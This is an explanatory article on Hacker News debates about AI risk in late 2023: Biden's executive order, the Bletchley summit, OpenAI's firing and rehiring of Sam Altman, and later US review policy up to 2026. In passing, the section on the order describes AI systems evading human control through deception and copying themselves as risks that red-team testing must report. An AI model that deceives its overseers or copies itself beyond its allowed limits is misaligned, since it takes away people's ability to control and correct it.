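# Hacker News on AI risk, October to December 2023: the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the OpenAI crisis

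## Hacker News and the events its users discussed

Hacker News is a discussion website for people who work in software and start-ups. Y Combinator, an investment firm that backs young technology companies, owns and funds it. In the last quarter of 2023, its users argued at length about artificial intelligence and the news about it. Within four weeks, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the technology's dangers, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, a former president of Y Combinator.

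Two terms recur in the arguments. The first is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. In its statement on firing Altman, reproduced in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), the board restated the company's mission as making sure that AGI "benefits all humanity". The second is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some users thought this was the most serious question of the age, while others thought it was science fiction or a sales pitch.

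### How the site works

The programmer and investor Paul Graham launched Hacker News on February 19, 2007, as Startup News, according to Wikipedia's article *Hacker News*. Anyone can read the site, but posting and voting require an account. A user submits a link to an article, or a question under the heading "Ask HN". Other users comment underneath and reply to one another's comments, so the discussion branches. A submission and its comments are called a thread.

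Users upvote the submissions they like, and these votes raise a submission's points. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic rule for ranking stories on the front page is to divide a story's points by a power of the time since its submission. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) calls the exponent "gravity". If gravity were 2, a story twice as old as another would need four times the points to rank equally. Comments within a thread are ranked the same way. Other factors can push a story down, including complaints from users, software that demotes "overheated" discussions, and action by moderators.

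A post's points may not match its upvotes, because anti-abuse software discards some votes. sunilkumarc (2014) asked in *Ask HN* how the counting worked, and one user replied that only dang, a moderator, knew. Users can't downvote stories, but those with enough karma (roughly, the upvotes on a person's posts minus the downvotes) can downvote comments, which makes them fade on the page.

Users can flag a story they dislike, which means reporting it as a breach of the guidelines or as something that does not belong. Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* said that flagging required only 30 karma, and that moderators review flags and withdraw the privilege from people who abuse it. Enough flags can kill a post, hiding it from normal view unless other users vouch for it.

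The current Hacker News guidelines, parts of which may be newer than 2023, allow anything that "gratifies one's intellectual curiosity". They exclude most stories about politics, crime, sports and celebrities, and treat anything television news would cover as probably off-topic. By that rule, an executive order, a summit of governments and the sacking of a famous chief executive were all doubtful cases. But the guidelines make an exception for evidence of "some interesting new phenomenon", and users evidently thought that AI qualified.

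Altman had closer ties to the site than most people in the news. He was president of Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, from 2014 to 2019, and he used the site as "sama". His submissions include a note thanking the moderators dang and sctb, which received 950 points in November 2018, and an essay on how to be successful, which received 894 two months later.

In its FAQ, Hacker News describes its team as editorially independent and states that "we moderate less, not more" when Y Combinator or one of its start-ups is the topic. If the moderators extended that policy to Altman, who once ran Y Combinator, the story of his firing would have stayed higher on the page than a comparable story about someone else. This may explain a small part of the size of the reaction.

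### The events and the threads

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) set out federal AI policy on a Monday, and the British summit opened that Wednesday. About 150 people from governments, industry and universities attended, according to Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the first day, the participating countries issued a joint declaration, which Meyer called a solid start in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (2023). OpenAI fired Altman two weeks after the summit closed.

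| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30 | President Biden issues the executive order on AI |
| November 1–2 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| November 17 | OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman |
| November 22 | OpenAI's agreement in principle on Altman's return |
| November 22 | Reuters report on Q* |

The date of Altman's return depends on the time zone. Willison (2023) logged OpenAI's announcement under November 22, while Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) placed the return late on Tuesday, November 21. The Reuters article also started the argument over Q*, the reported name of an OpenAI research project on mathematical problem solving. Hetzner (2023) relayed the story in *Fortune* the next morning, in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*.

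The threads on these events varied widely in size. One submission on the executive order had 334 comments when a second thread on the order linked to it. The thread on Altman's firing reached 2,530 comments and 5,710 points, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a table of submissions that link to OpenAI's own website. A separate thread covered his return. In a side discussion, the user andrewstuart came back "a few days later" to confront all the earlier commenters with a Bloomberg report on the talks to reinstate Altman.

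The firing drew far more points than anything else about OpenAI that year. The release of GPT-4 in March was second in Plushcap's table, with 4,091 points, but the two threads had about the same number of comments (GPT-4 had 2,507).

Heavy traffic strained Hacker News during the discussion of the firing. "Our poor single-core server process has smoke coming out its ears", a moderator wrote in the thread. The moderator asked readers to log out, since pages load much faster for visitors without an account and this spares the server, then edited the comment to suggest a private browser window instead, so that nobody would have to log back in. The moderator also split the thread into smaller pages. These measures may not have been enough. That evening, a user in the thread *A torrid love affair with GPT-5 has not been ruled out* (Rhaomi, 2023), on the forum MetaFilter, reported that Hacker News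 had just gone down.

Users kept submitting stories about the crisis at OpenAI. A feed of Hacker News titles has three separate entries for the letter in which the company's staff threatened to quit, and another for a tweet in which Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, expressed regret. The site can limit such repetition. In 2014, someone writing on its behalf explained in the discussion under edwintorok's submission *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)* that stories about the National Security Agency had once carried a weak penalty, to stop copycat and follow-up posts from clogging the front page. The moderators may have done the same in November 2023, but many such posts still got through.

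### Was it really the third-biggest story ever?

In *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?*, written while votes were still coming in, soneca pointed out that the post about the firing had become the third most upvoted in the site's history, passing the announcement of Steve Jobs's death in 2011. This made little sense to soneca, who thought Jobs was a much bigger figure and that a death matters more than a dismissal.

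Several people objected that Hacker News had far fewer users in 2011. One of them, crazygringo, did the arithmetic, using another user's record of average scores. The Jobs story had 4,338 points, in a week when the average front-page story had 62.68. In the week of the firing the average was 145.54. Dividing the second average by the first gives an inflation factor of about 2.32, and so

4,338 × (145.54 ÷ 62.68) ≈ 10,073.

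Altman's firing had 5,341 points at that time. Measured in 2023 points, the death of Jobs was almost twice as big a story. The gap is only slightly smaller with the later count of 5,710 for Altman's firing.

This calculation is rough. It assumes that the biggest stories grow in proportion to the average story, which nobody in the thread checked. Each weekly average also presumably includes the story being compared with it. This inflates both averages, but the 2011 one more, because the Jobs story had 69 times its week's average and the Altman story had 37 times. If the front page carried about as many stories in both weeks, excluding these two would raise the factor and put Jobs further ahead.

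So crazygringo was right about Jobs. But soneca had meanwhile added that Jobs was only a reference point, and that the real puzzle was why the story about the firing ranked third among everything ever posted. Inflation explains part of that, since it favours recent stories over older ones, but it cannot explain why the story outscored the one about GPT-4 by 40 percent when they were posted only eight months apart.

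### Why users cared

The thread received forty-four answers. The top answer, by DavidSJ, lists most of the reasons that others gave separately: the firing was unexpected in a year of great success for OpenAI, the board's statement nearly accused Altman of serious wrongdoing, and the news broke during market hours and surprised investors. The firing also exposed a split in the company that outsiders had barely known about, which DavidSJ thought was central to the debate over existential risk.

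Surprise was the most common theme. The user 542458 reversed the comparison with Jobs, arguing that if Apple had suddenly fired him at the height of its revival and publicly accused him of lying, that would have been a bigger story than his death. Another user noted that people had known Jobs was ill.

The lack of an explanation also made people want to speculate, karaterobot wrote, "which means lots of comments". _sword described two theories that were already circulating. In one, Altman had hidden evidence of AGI from the board or pushed development at a pace that scared it. In the other, the board objected to the commercial products that OpenAI had announced at its developer conference earlier that month. wood_spirit made a bolder guess, that Altman's offence "must be criminal, litigious or extremely commercially disloyal" and that investors would avoid him, but Altman returned to OpenAI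 within the week.

Many users had a practical interest in the crisis because they had built products on OpenAI's models, which they reached through an interface the company could close. One feared it would do so if it now decided to put research before business. Another pointed to the people who were building custom versions of ChatGPT for a store that had not opened yet.

Others attributed it to who uses the site. The user abetusk called Hacker News the "water cooler" of Silicon Valley and said this was office gossip about a man whom many start-up founders had met. The same user guessed that most accounts with over 10,000 karma belong to people affiliated with Y Combinator, but had no figures. Some answers were rude about the affair. The user civilitty wrote that "we love drama" and that Elon Musk had become predictable.

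Only six or seven of the forty-four answers mention safety, danger or AGI, which is striking given how the crisis was later remembered. One user, motohagiography, tied the firing to the summit two weeks earlier, writing that politicians had only just met to ask whether the technology needed something like a non-proliferation agreement, and now an emergency required "jettisoning the project leader".

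One user, fsaddfsaklj, doubted that any of these answers could be trusted, arguing that people who are asked why they upvoted something give a reason they made up afterwards. The user thought the real reason was enjoyment of a great man's fall, which also draws people to theatres and tabloids. This claim is unkind and can't be tested from the thread, but it is a fair warning against reading the answers as a survey of motives.

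Users also flagged soneca's question. It had 129 points when crazygringo noticed the flag and complained that nothing about the question seemed to deserve it. Nobody gave a reason for flagging it. The episode shows that a modest number of people can mark a discussion as unwelcome while a larger number are enjoying it.

### What the threads can show

These threads are good evidence of the arguments people made in the autumn of 2023, and the words they used, before anyone knew how things would turn out. It is harder to judge from them how many people believed those arguments, because the commenters were self-selected from a readership that already leaned towards software and start-ups, and most people who voted on the news of the firing wrote nothing.

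Hacker News tells its users to upvote stories they find intellectually interesting, so the 5,710 points on the story about Sam Altman's firing don't show whether users thought the board was heroic or incompetent. A comment's rank is slightly better evidence of what users thought, but it also depends on when the comment was posted. In one of the threads on the executive order, a user complained that early comments set the tone and that the top ones often come from people who have read only the headline.

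Long threads also drift off topic, so a count of their comments includes some that have little to do with the event. Near the start of the firing thread, users move from the board's motives to whether China can only copy Western technology, then to utopian ideology, Marx and the death toll of the Gulag, before someone returns to shipping untested software.

The surviving copies are also hard to interpret because many have lost the comment scores and some have lost the usernames. The copy of soneca's thread keeps the names, so readers can see that crazygringo wrote two of the forty-four answers. The copy of the firing thread has no names, so readers can't tell whether ten comments that agree came from ten people or from one person posting ten times.

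## The executive order and the Bletchley summit: safety rule or regulatory capture

Biden's executive order fills 36 pages of the *Federal Register*, but Hacker News users argued mainly about its requirement that the developers of the largest AI models report to the government. Many thought this would greatly help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft while doing little for safety. They called it regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

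### What the order required

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Such a model is trained on broad data and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

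Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process and the finished model. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until a federal standards agency wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any testing they had done in areas such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Biden cited as his legal basis the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

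The order set provisional limits, which the Secretary of Commerce was to replace and then update regularly:

| What had to be reported | Provisional limit |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

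Nothing in these provisions let the government block a model. A company could file alarming test results and release the model the next day.

Many early commenters could not have known this, because the White House had published only a fact sheet. It described the duty as covering any foundation model that "poses a serious risk", without giving a number, and promised that the measures would make AI systems safe "before companies make them public". One user asked whether Meta would be forbidden to release Llama 3, its next open model, if it failed the government's safety test, and another replied "Yes." A different user admitted having no idea what "safety tests" meant without the full text, but still called the order toothless.

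### The argument for capture

Few commenters spelled out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing and paperwork cost about the same whether a company is large or small.
2. Large companies can afford this. Start-ups and the people behind open models, which anyone may download and run, cannot.
3. The rule therefore removes competitors, and the large companies gain.
4. Fear of human extinction makes politicians willing to adopt such rules, so the large companies also gain from the fear.

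One user imagined a testing regime that would require a team of 20, which an established company could easily afford but a newcomer could not. Another predicted an industry of auditors who would invent checklists and then certify compliance with them "for a reasonable fee".

Users supported the claim about fear by citing two well-known researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He thought that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who had warned about AI, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research, and that if those people succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said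 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

These statements show that two experts believed the argument, but they are weak evidence that it is right. LeCun's employer published open models and stood to lose from rules against them. Anyone who dismisses Altman's warnings because of his interests should discount LeCun's statements for the same reason. A company can also profit from a fear that is justified.

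### Who would have had to report

The argument depends heavily on whom the rule covered, and some users thought it covered almost everybody. One wrote "Oops, I made a regulated artificial intelligence!" and posted a few lines of Python that pick at random between pizza and ice cream when asked what to have for dinner.

The joke has some basis, because the order borrowed an existing legal definition of AI that begins with any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The dinner program makes a recommendation. It fits less well with the rest of the definition, which is about perceiving an environment and abstracting those perceptions into a model, though a lawyer might be able to argue that it qualifies. Even then, its author would have had nothing to report, because the reporting limit was 10^26 training operations and the program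 has no parameters and no training.

A different user did the sums for real hardware. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs up to 3,958 trillion low-precision operations per second. So the user divided the limit by this rate, and by the 86,400 seconds in a day:

10^23 ÷ (3.958 × 10^15) ÷ 86,400 ≈ 292 days

The user concluded from this that the limit was "not that high", since one chip would produce a regulated model within a year. But 10^23 is the limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the general limit is a thousand times higher. At the same rate, one H100 would need about 800 years to reach the general limit, and 10,000 of them would need 29 days. Real training would take longer, because 3,958 trillion is a peak rate that training runs do not sustain.

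The reporting limit for clusters was higher still, at about 25,000 H100s in a single data centre, again at the peak rate. A start-up working on an ordinary language model in 2023 had nothing to report, and neither did a hobbyist who fine-tuned someone else's model on a few chips.

The user's worry was more reasonable for biology. Ten H100s, which a small company could afford, could in theory reach 10^23 operations in about a month. But Biden aimed the duty at dual-use foundation models, so the company might still have been exempt if its model had fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The order does not make clear how the parameter count and the biological limit fit together.

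GPT-4, the most famous model on the market in the autumn of 2023, was probably not covered by the reporting rule, although another commenter thought that "something like GPT4 probably falls under reporting guidelines". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train it, a fifth of the general limit. The rule was written for the next generation of models, and companies already planning models above the limit had to report their plans.

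The same commenter made a better point about the future, estimating that the computing power of graphics chips had grown a thousandfold in ten years, so a limit that only the largest companies reach today may catch much smaller firms later. Someone replied that the limits were explicitly temporary, quoted the sentence that told the Secretary to update them, and asked why people were "complaining about phantoms". That reply is fair about the order itself. However, officials could also lower the limits when updating them, and the capture argument is most plausible as a prediction about how they would use that power.

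### Did the industry want this?

Some users rejected the idea of capture for other reasons. One argued that technology companies almost never seek regulation, because their money and their workers' skills move easily from one trend to the next. A steel company wants protection for the mills it is stuck with, but a software company that loses one market can retool for another. This user saw the order as a political bargain, "long on symbolism and short on real impact", that gave Biden the industry's support and the industry a better reputation.

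This fits AI poorly, though it may be right about software in general. Altman had asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Training a large model also takes data centres, which resemble steel mills much more than an office of programmers does.

One user doubted that newcomers could compete with or without the order, and pointed to Anthropic, the most recent company to join the leaders, which had needed a critical mass of former OpenAI staff and $700 million in a year. If that is right, lack of money kept small firms out long before any rule did. Another user said the field had no real incumbents, because only the hardware makers were making serious money from AI. These views can't both be right, but either one weakens the claim that secure incumbents were using regulation to shut out newcomers who were about to compete with them.

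Users who saw regulatory capture also recommended a talk by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley on how regulation serves the companies it governs. A critic in the later thread answered that anyone can pick cases of too much or too little regulation to suit their side, and that the talk contained nothing specific about AI. When another user found little in the order that would protect established companies, someone replied that "There hasn't been time yet for a single revolving-door hire," since an agency must exist before anyone can capture it.

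### The plutonium analogy

One user did not believe that AI threatened human existence, but argued that if it did, governments should control it much as they control weapons-grade plutonium. Nobody complains, the user said, that plutonium rules are unfair to start-ups. The user thought critics should dispute the prediction of extinction, because harm to competition is no answer to someone who believes it.

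This is the best reply to the capture argument in either thread, because it separates two disputes that most commenters treated as one, over whether the danger is real and whether the rule would work. The first was the larger dispute and returned during the OpenAI crisis. But a person can accept the danger and still oppose the rule because they think it won't work. In the later thread, a sceptic told supporters of regulation that they had to show both that AI brings risks of its own, which the sceptic thought easy, and that federal regulation would reduce them, for which the sceptic wished them "good luck". The sceptic advised them to address proliferation in particular.

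The analogy to plutonium is weak here because plutonium is a scarce metal that takes a reactor to produce, whereas a trained model is a file. One user wrote that "a single hero with a USB drive" could release a model to the world. Another compared AI to guns, saying that if a government bans a rifle, people sell kits, and if it bans the kits, people download designs and print the parts.

The analogy works better for the chips, because ten thousand H100s are expensive, draw a lot of power and sit in a building that inspectors can visit. This is presumably why Biden wanted reports on clusters as well as on models. Rules about chips can reach a model while it is in training, but they can't recover the file after someone has published or stolen it.

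### Regulate applications, not research

A popular compromise was to leave research alone and regulate how people use AI. One user wanted laws against automating insurance claims and life-or-death decisions. Another preferred compulsory compensation for victims of automated errors, arguing that insurers and banks would fix their systems once mistakes cost them money. A third said courts had already denied people bail on the advice of software, and those people had no legal way to question it.

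These proposals address harms that were already happening. They do less about the dangers in Biden's definition, such as help with making a biological weapon, because a criminal using a model for that will ignore the rule. The developer may be the only party a regulator can reach in time to prevent the harm.

A user in the later thread also objected to the capture argument on economic grounds, saying that regulators should set standards for the few companies that make the models and hold them liable, instead of pursuing the countless firms that use them. Without such protection, the user argued, only companies rich enough to absorb a lawsuit would dare to build applications, which might leave that work to "the few specialist technology companies". So a rule that burdens the largest developers might help small businesses. Nobody in the thread offered figures, but the argument shows that who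 gains from a rule doesn't depend only on compliance costs.

### Other countries

Users also objected that an American order could not bind anyone abroad. Some expected research to move overseas, or China to gain an advantage. The Bletchley summit was a modest attempt at an answer. Security Boulevard's *28 Nations+EU Agree to Test in Turing’s Huts* (2023) reported that twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but the signatories only "encourage" them to be transparent about their plans. The declaration contains no compute limit and no penalty.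 City AM's *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* noted the summit's most definite result, which was more meetings, in South Korea after six months and in France after a year. One of the academics quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* thought it was a good start but wanted to keep the conversation from being "captured by the existing tech giants". Searches by topic turned up no readable Hacker News thread on the summit, so users' views of the declaration can't be compared with their views of the order.

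### Would the courts strike it down?

Several users expected judges to strike down the order. One called it a "major constitutional overreach" and assumed that courts would overturn it at the first challenge.

Their objections were of two kinds, and some were about free speech. A federal appeals court had once ruled, in a case about publishing encryption software, that source code is protected speech. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A user argued that the government likewise could not forbid the release of an AI model. This would have been a serious argument against a ban on publication, but the order only required reporting.

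Other users thought Biden was usurping the powers of Congress. They said Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure the supply of goods for national defence, and the White House was using it to regulate an industry "by executive fiat". Defenders replied that the act gives presidents broad control over critical materials, and that an executive order only instructs federal agencies. The objection about Congress's powers was stronger than the one about speech, because requiring test results from software companies is quite different from securing supplies of steel. But confidence that the order would fail its first legal challenge was unjustified. As one user said, it was "a bit ambitious" to assume that something is unconstitutional because you dislike it.

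Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It had lasted less than fifteen months. In a further order, which the Federal Register (2025) published that month, Trump told three senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old one. The user who came closest to seeing that a later president could revoke the order thought legislation would be better in theory, but that the current Congress could not write a better bill than "a wet speak and spell".

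### Federal review in 2026

The federal government has since returned to reviewing AI models, now through a voluntary framework. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars using the section that creates the framework to impose any mandatory licence or preclearance. It also replaces the count of training operations with a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the National Security Agency uses to decide which models qualify.

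This avoids a fixed limit that falls behind the hardware, but it prevents outsiders from doing the arithmetic that Hacker News users did in 2023. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The White House finished the framework in August and kept it secret. A records request produced 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed it only "very partly".

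The complaint that AI rules favour large companies returned in 2026 with better evidence. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The 2023 limit was public, so developers could see that they fell below it, whereas a small developer in September 2026 could not read the rules.

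The system is still formally voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and the AI task force he set up discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

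Current policy may be stricter in practice than the June order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach, although the order rules it out on paper. The user who answered "Yes" about Llama 3 was wrong about Biden's order, but the answer would be closer to the truth now. Three proposals before Congress would give the government an explicit power to block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

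## The firing of Altman: who controlled OpenAI

Eighteen days after Biden signed the executive order, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within a week. Hacker News users argued during those days over whether control of the company really lay with the directors, who had the legal power to fire him, or with the people who supplied its money, computers and labour.

### Five days in November

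The directors fired Altman in a video meeting at noon on Friday, November 17, according to an account by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a user copied into the Hacker News thread on the firing. Brockman chaired the board but took no part in the meeting, and learned of the decision minutes later. In a public statement quoted by OODA Loop, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. He quit that day, as did the senior researchers Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor.

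Over the weekend, Murati and other executives pressed the directors to resign and bring Altman back, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, led the negotiations. The directors agreed in principle to resign but did not. On Sunday night they hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reported that Shear was the third chief executive in three days, and that Altman and Brockman were going to Microsoft to lead a new research unit.

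In a letter on Monday, the staff threatened to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, who had voted for the firing. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories accused the directors of jeopardising the nonprofit's mission. The board's defenders mainly accused Altman of the same thing.

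By Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed in principle to take Altman back under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only previous director to stay. Altman's return became official a week later, when Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to Fortune (2023).

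### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for investors. One user explained in the firing thread that everyone who worked for the subsidiary or invested in it had to sign an agreement that put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit.

The subsidiary also capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Jayakumark, in the thread on the three researchers' resignations, thought this cap meant very little. At a hundred times the investment, $10 billion from Microsoft would entitle it to

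100 × $10 billion = $1 trillion

before the nonprofit received a dollar. OpenAI had set the hundredfold cap for its first investors and said it expected lower ones later, so Microsoft's was probably lower. But any cap of that order was so distant that the nonprofit's power in 2023 came from its control of the board, and hardly at all from its claim on future profits.

Another user compared a company to a parliamentary democracy, with the executives as the cabinet, the directors as the parliament and the shareholders as the voters. This fairly describes an ordinary company, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no voters. Its directors chose their own successors and could remove one another by majority vote.

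The board had six directors before the crisis. Sutskever, D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley voted to fire Altman. Four is the smallest possible majority of six, so the firing needed Sutskever's vote. Once Altman and Brockman were gone, the board had four members, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still outvoted him. They could legally have stayed on the board and kept Altman out.

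### The case for the board

Many of the board's defenders simply explained this structure to people judging OpenAI as an ordinary start-up. minzi, who took no side on the decision, pointed out that the board "was not set up to care at all about shareholder value". When a user in the firing thread complained that OpenAI had given power to laymen detached from its work, another answered that the directors were presumably there to do exactly what they did.

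Fluorescence argued that firing Altman was right if he had failed to keep OpenAI true to its founding principles. Fluorescence added that if Altman and Brockman now took the staff to a commercial venture, that would prove they had never been sincere about the mission.

Shank's objection was better than the complaints about investors because it accepted the board's authority and aims. Shank argued that if the staff followed Altman to a new company, it would probably be an ordinary one with no profit cap, and none of the safeguards in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft would apply to it. The directors' attempt to protect the mission would then have left it less protected than before.

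Two users thought OpenAI's rules would make this worse. thekoma recalled that under its charter OpenAI would stop its work and help any organisation that came closer to its goal. Jayakumark expected this to force OpenAI to work with Altman's new company. Neither mentioned that the promise covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to building AGI. The directors had just fired Altman for a lack of candour, so they were unlikely to describe his new company that way.

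### Who can fire a nonprofit's board?

The longest argument about control began in the resignations thread on Hacker News, when mirzap predicted that "the board will be fired" and Altman would return. chasd00 asked who fires the board of a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. mirzap answered, "They resign under public pressure, I guess?" Rastonbury asked why board members would resign if they were advancing the nonprofit's goals and Altman was endangering those goals. mirzap later admitted misspeaking, since nobody formally had the power to fire the board, but maintained that pressure from the public and investors could be just as influential.

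That turned out to be a good description of what happened. andrewstuart gave a much more confident answer that was wrong in almost every detail:

- **The price.** andrewstuart wrote that Microsoft had paid $50 billion for half of OpenAI. It had invested $13 billion, a figure that appears in the Bloomberg article andrewstuart later pasted into the thread as vindication. A planned share sale valued OpenAI at $80 to $90 billion, which would make half of it worth $40 to $45 billion, so the user may have confused what Microsoft paid with what half the company was worth.
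- **The stake.** Another user put Microsoft's share at 49 percent. Whatever the exact figure, it was a share in the subsidiary, as michpoch pointed out, and gave Microsoft no stake in the nonprofit above it.
- **The power.** andrewstuart concluded that Microsoft was "really in charge". jessriedel replied that it had no board seats, and that the founders had been very serious about ensuring this.

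Some of the corrections were also wrong. CPLX said there were no investors because OpenAI was a nonprofit, but this overlooked the subsidiary, which had taken billions of dollars from investors. egberts1 wrote of "hidden non-profit shareholders", which don't exist.

cthalupa, the most persistent defender of the legal view, concluded that "There is not a higher power than the board of the non-profit." This was right about the company but left out the government. State attorneys general supervise charities and can take their directors to court. Nobody in the exchange mentioned them, though they later had a large say in OpenAI's future.

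### The power of suppliers

DannyBee replied to cthalupa that Microsoft owned the computers OpenAI ran on, and that replacing them would take years even with the money, because Nvidia could not make chips fast enough. DannyBee added that, depending on the contract, Microsoft might owe OpenAI just credits for computing time, with only good faith to guarantee that machines would be available.

cthalupa doubted that Microsoft could legally do this, and noted that much of the same hardware was running OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's own products. Cutting it off would be "cutting off his nose to spite his face" for Nadella. DannyBee partly agreed, and thought a large corporation would most likely cut its losses.

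But Microsoft may have needed OpenAI less than this suggests. reissbaker said Microsoft had the legal right to run GPT-4 and sell access through its own cloud service, so it could keep serving customers if OpenAI collapsed. toomuchtodo said Microsoft could also hire Altman and the people who had left, give them computers, and build a replacement for OpenAI internally, since California broadly does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

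This was very close to what Microsoft offered to do. Its job offers gave the staff somewhere to go together, which made their threat to leave believable. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with 23 employees. Microsoft didn't have to cut off OpenAI's computing power as well, and there is no public sign that it did.

So andrewstuart was right that the board would lose to people with no vote on it, but wrong about the reason. Microsoft's stake gave it no power to remove directors, but it could help the employees leave, which would make the directors' authority nearly worthless.

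### Scoring the predictions

The resignations thread contains many forecasts, some of them very confident. In the surviving copy, every comment is dated only "2 years ago", so it is hard to tell how much users knew when they made their forecasts. The first two below clearly came before the weekend's negotiations were public, because andrewstuart returned days later with news of them.

| Prediction | User | Outcome |
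|---|---|---|
| The board will go and Altman will return | mirzap | Mostly right: Altman returned, and three of the four remaining directors left |
| The board and Sutskever will be gone within a month | andrewstuart | Partly right: D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Sutskever stayed at the company until May 2024 |
| The directors will not resign | klohto | Wrong about three of the four |
| Microsoft could hire Altman | toomuchtodo | Partly right: Microsoft announced it, but he went back to OpenAI instead |
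| Altman could not draw all the staff away | cthalupa | Never tested, but 97 percent threatened to leave |
| Altman will found a rival | karmasimida, schleck8 and others | Wrong |
| OpenAI will soon be "a shell of itself" | karmasimida | Wrong: it had about 4,500 employees in 2026 |

mirzap did best, but picked the wrong villain. The same comment blamed D'Angelo for the firing and said he "shouldn't sit on any board ever again", and he was the one director who kept his seat. andrewstuart's record is worse than the table suggests. Besides guaranteeing that the board would fall, this user wrote that it would be surprising if Altman came back, since he was now free to compete with OpenAI and defeat it.

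cthalupa's doubt about the staff was reasonable at the time. Only three researchers had resigned, nobody knew whether they were following Altman or avoiding the drama, and one of the most important technical people at OpenAI had apparently led the move against him. That person was Sutskever, who signed the letter two days later. martindbp added that OpenAI had already survived the departure of the people who founded Anthropic. But that group was a small fraction of the company, and the letter threatened to empty it.

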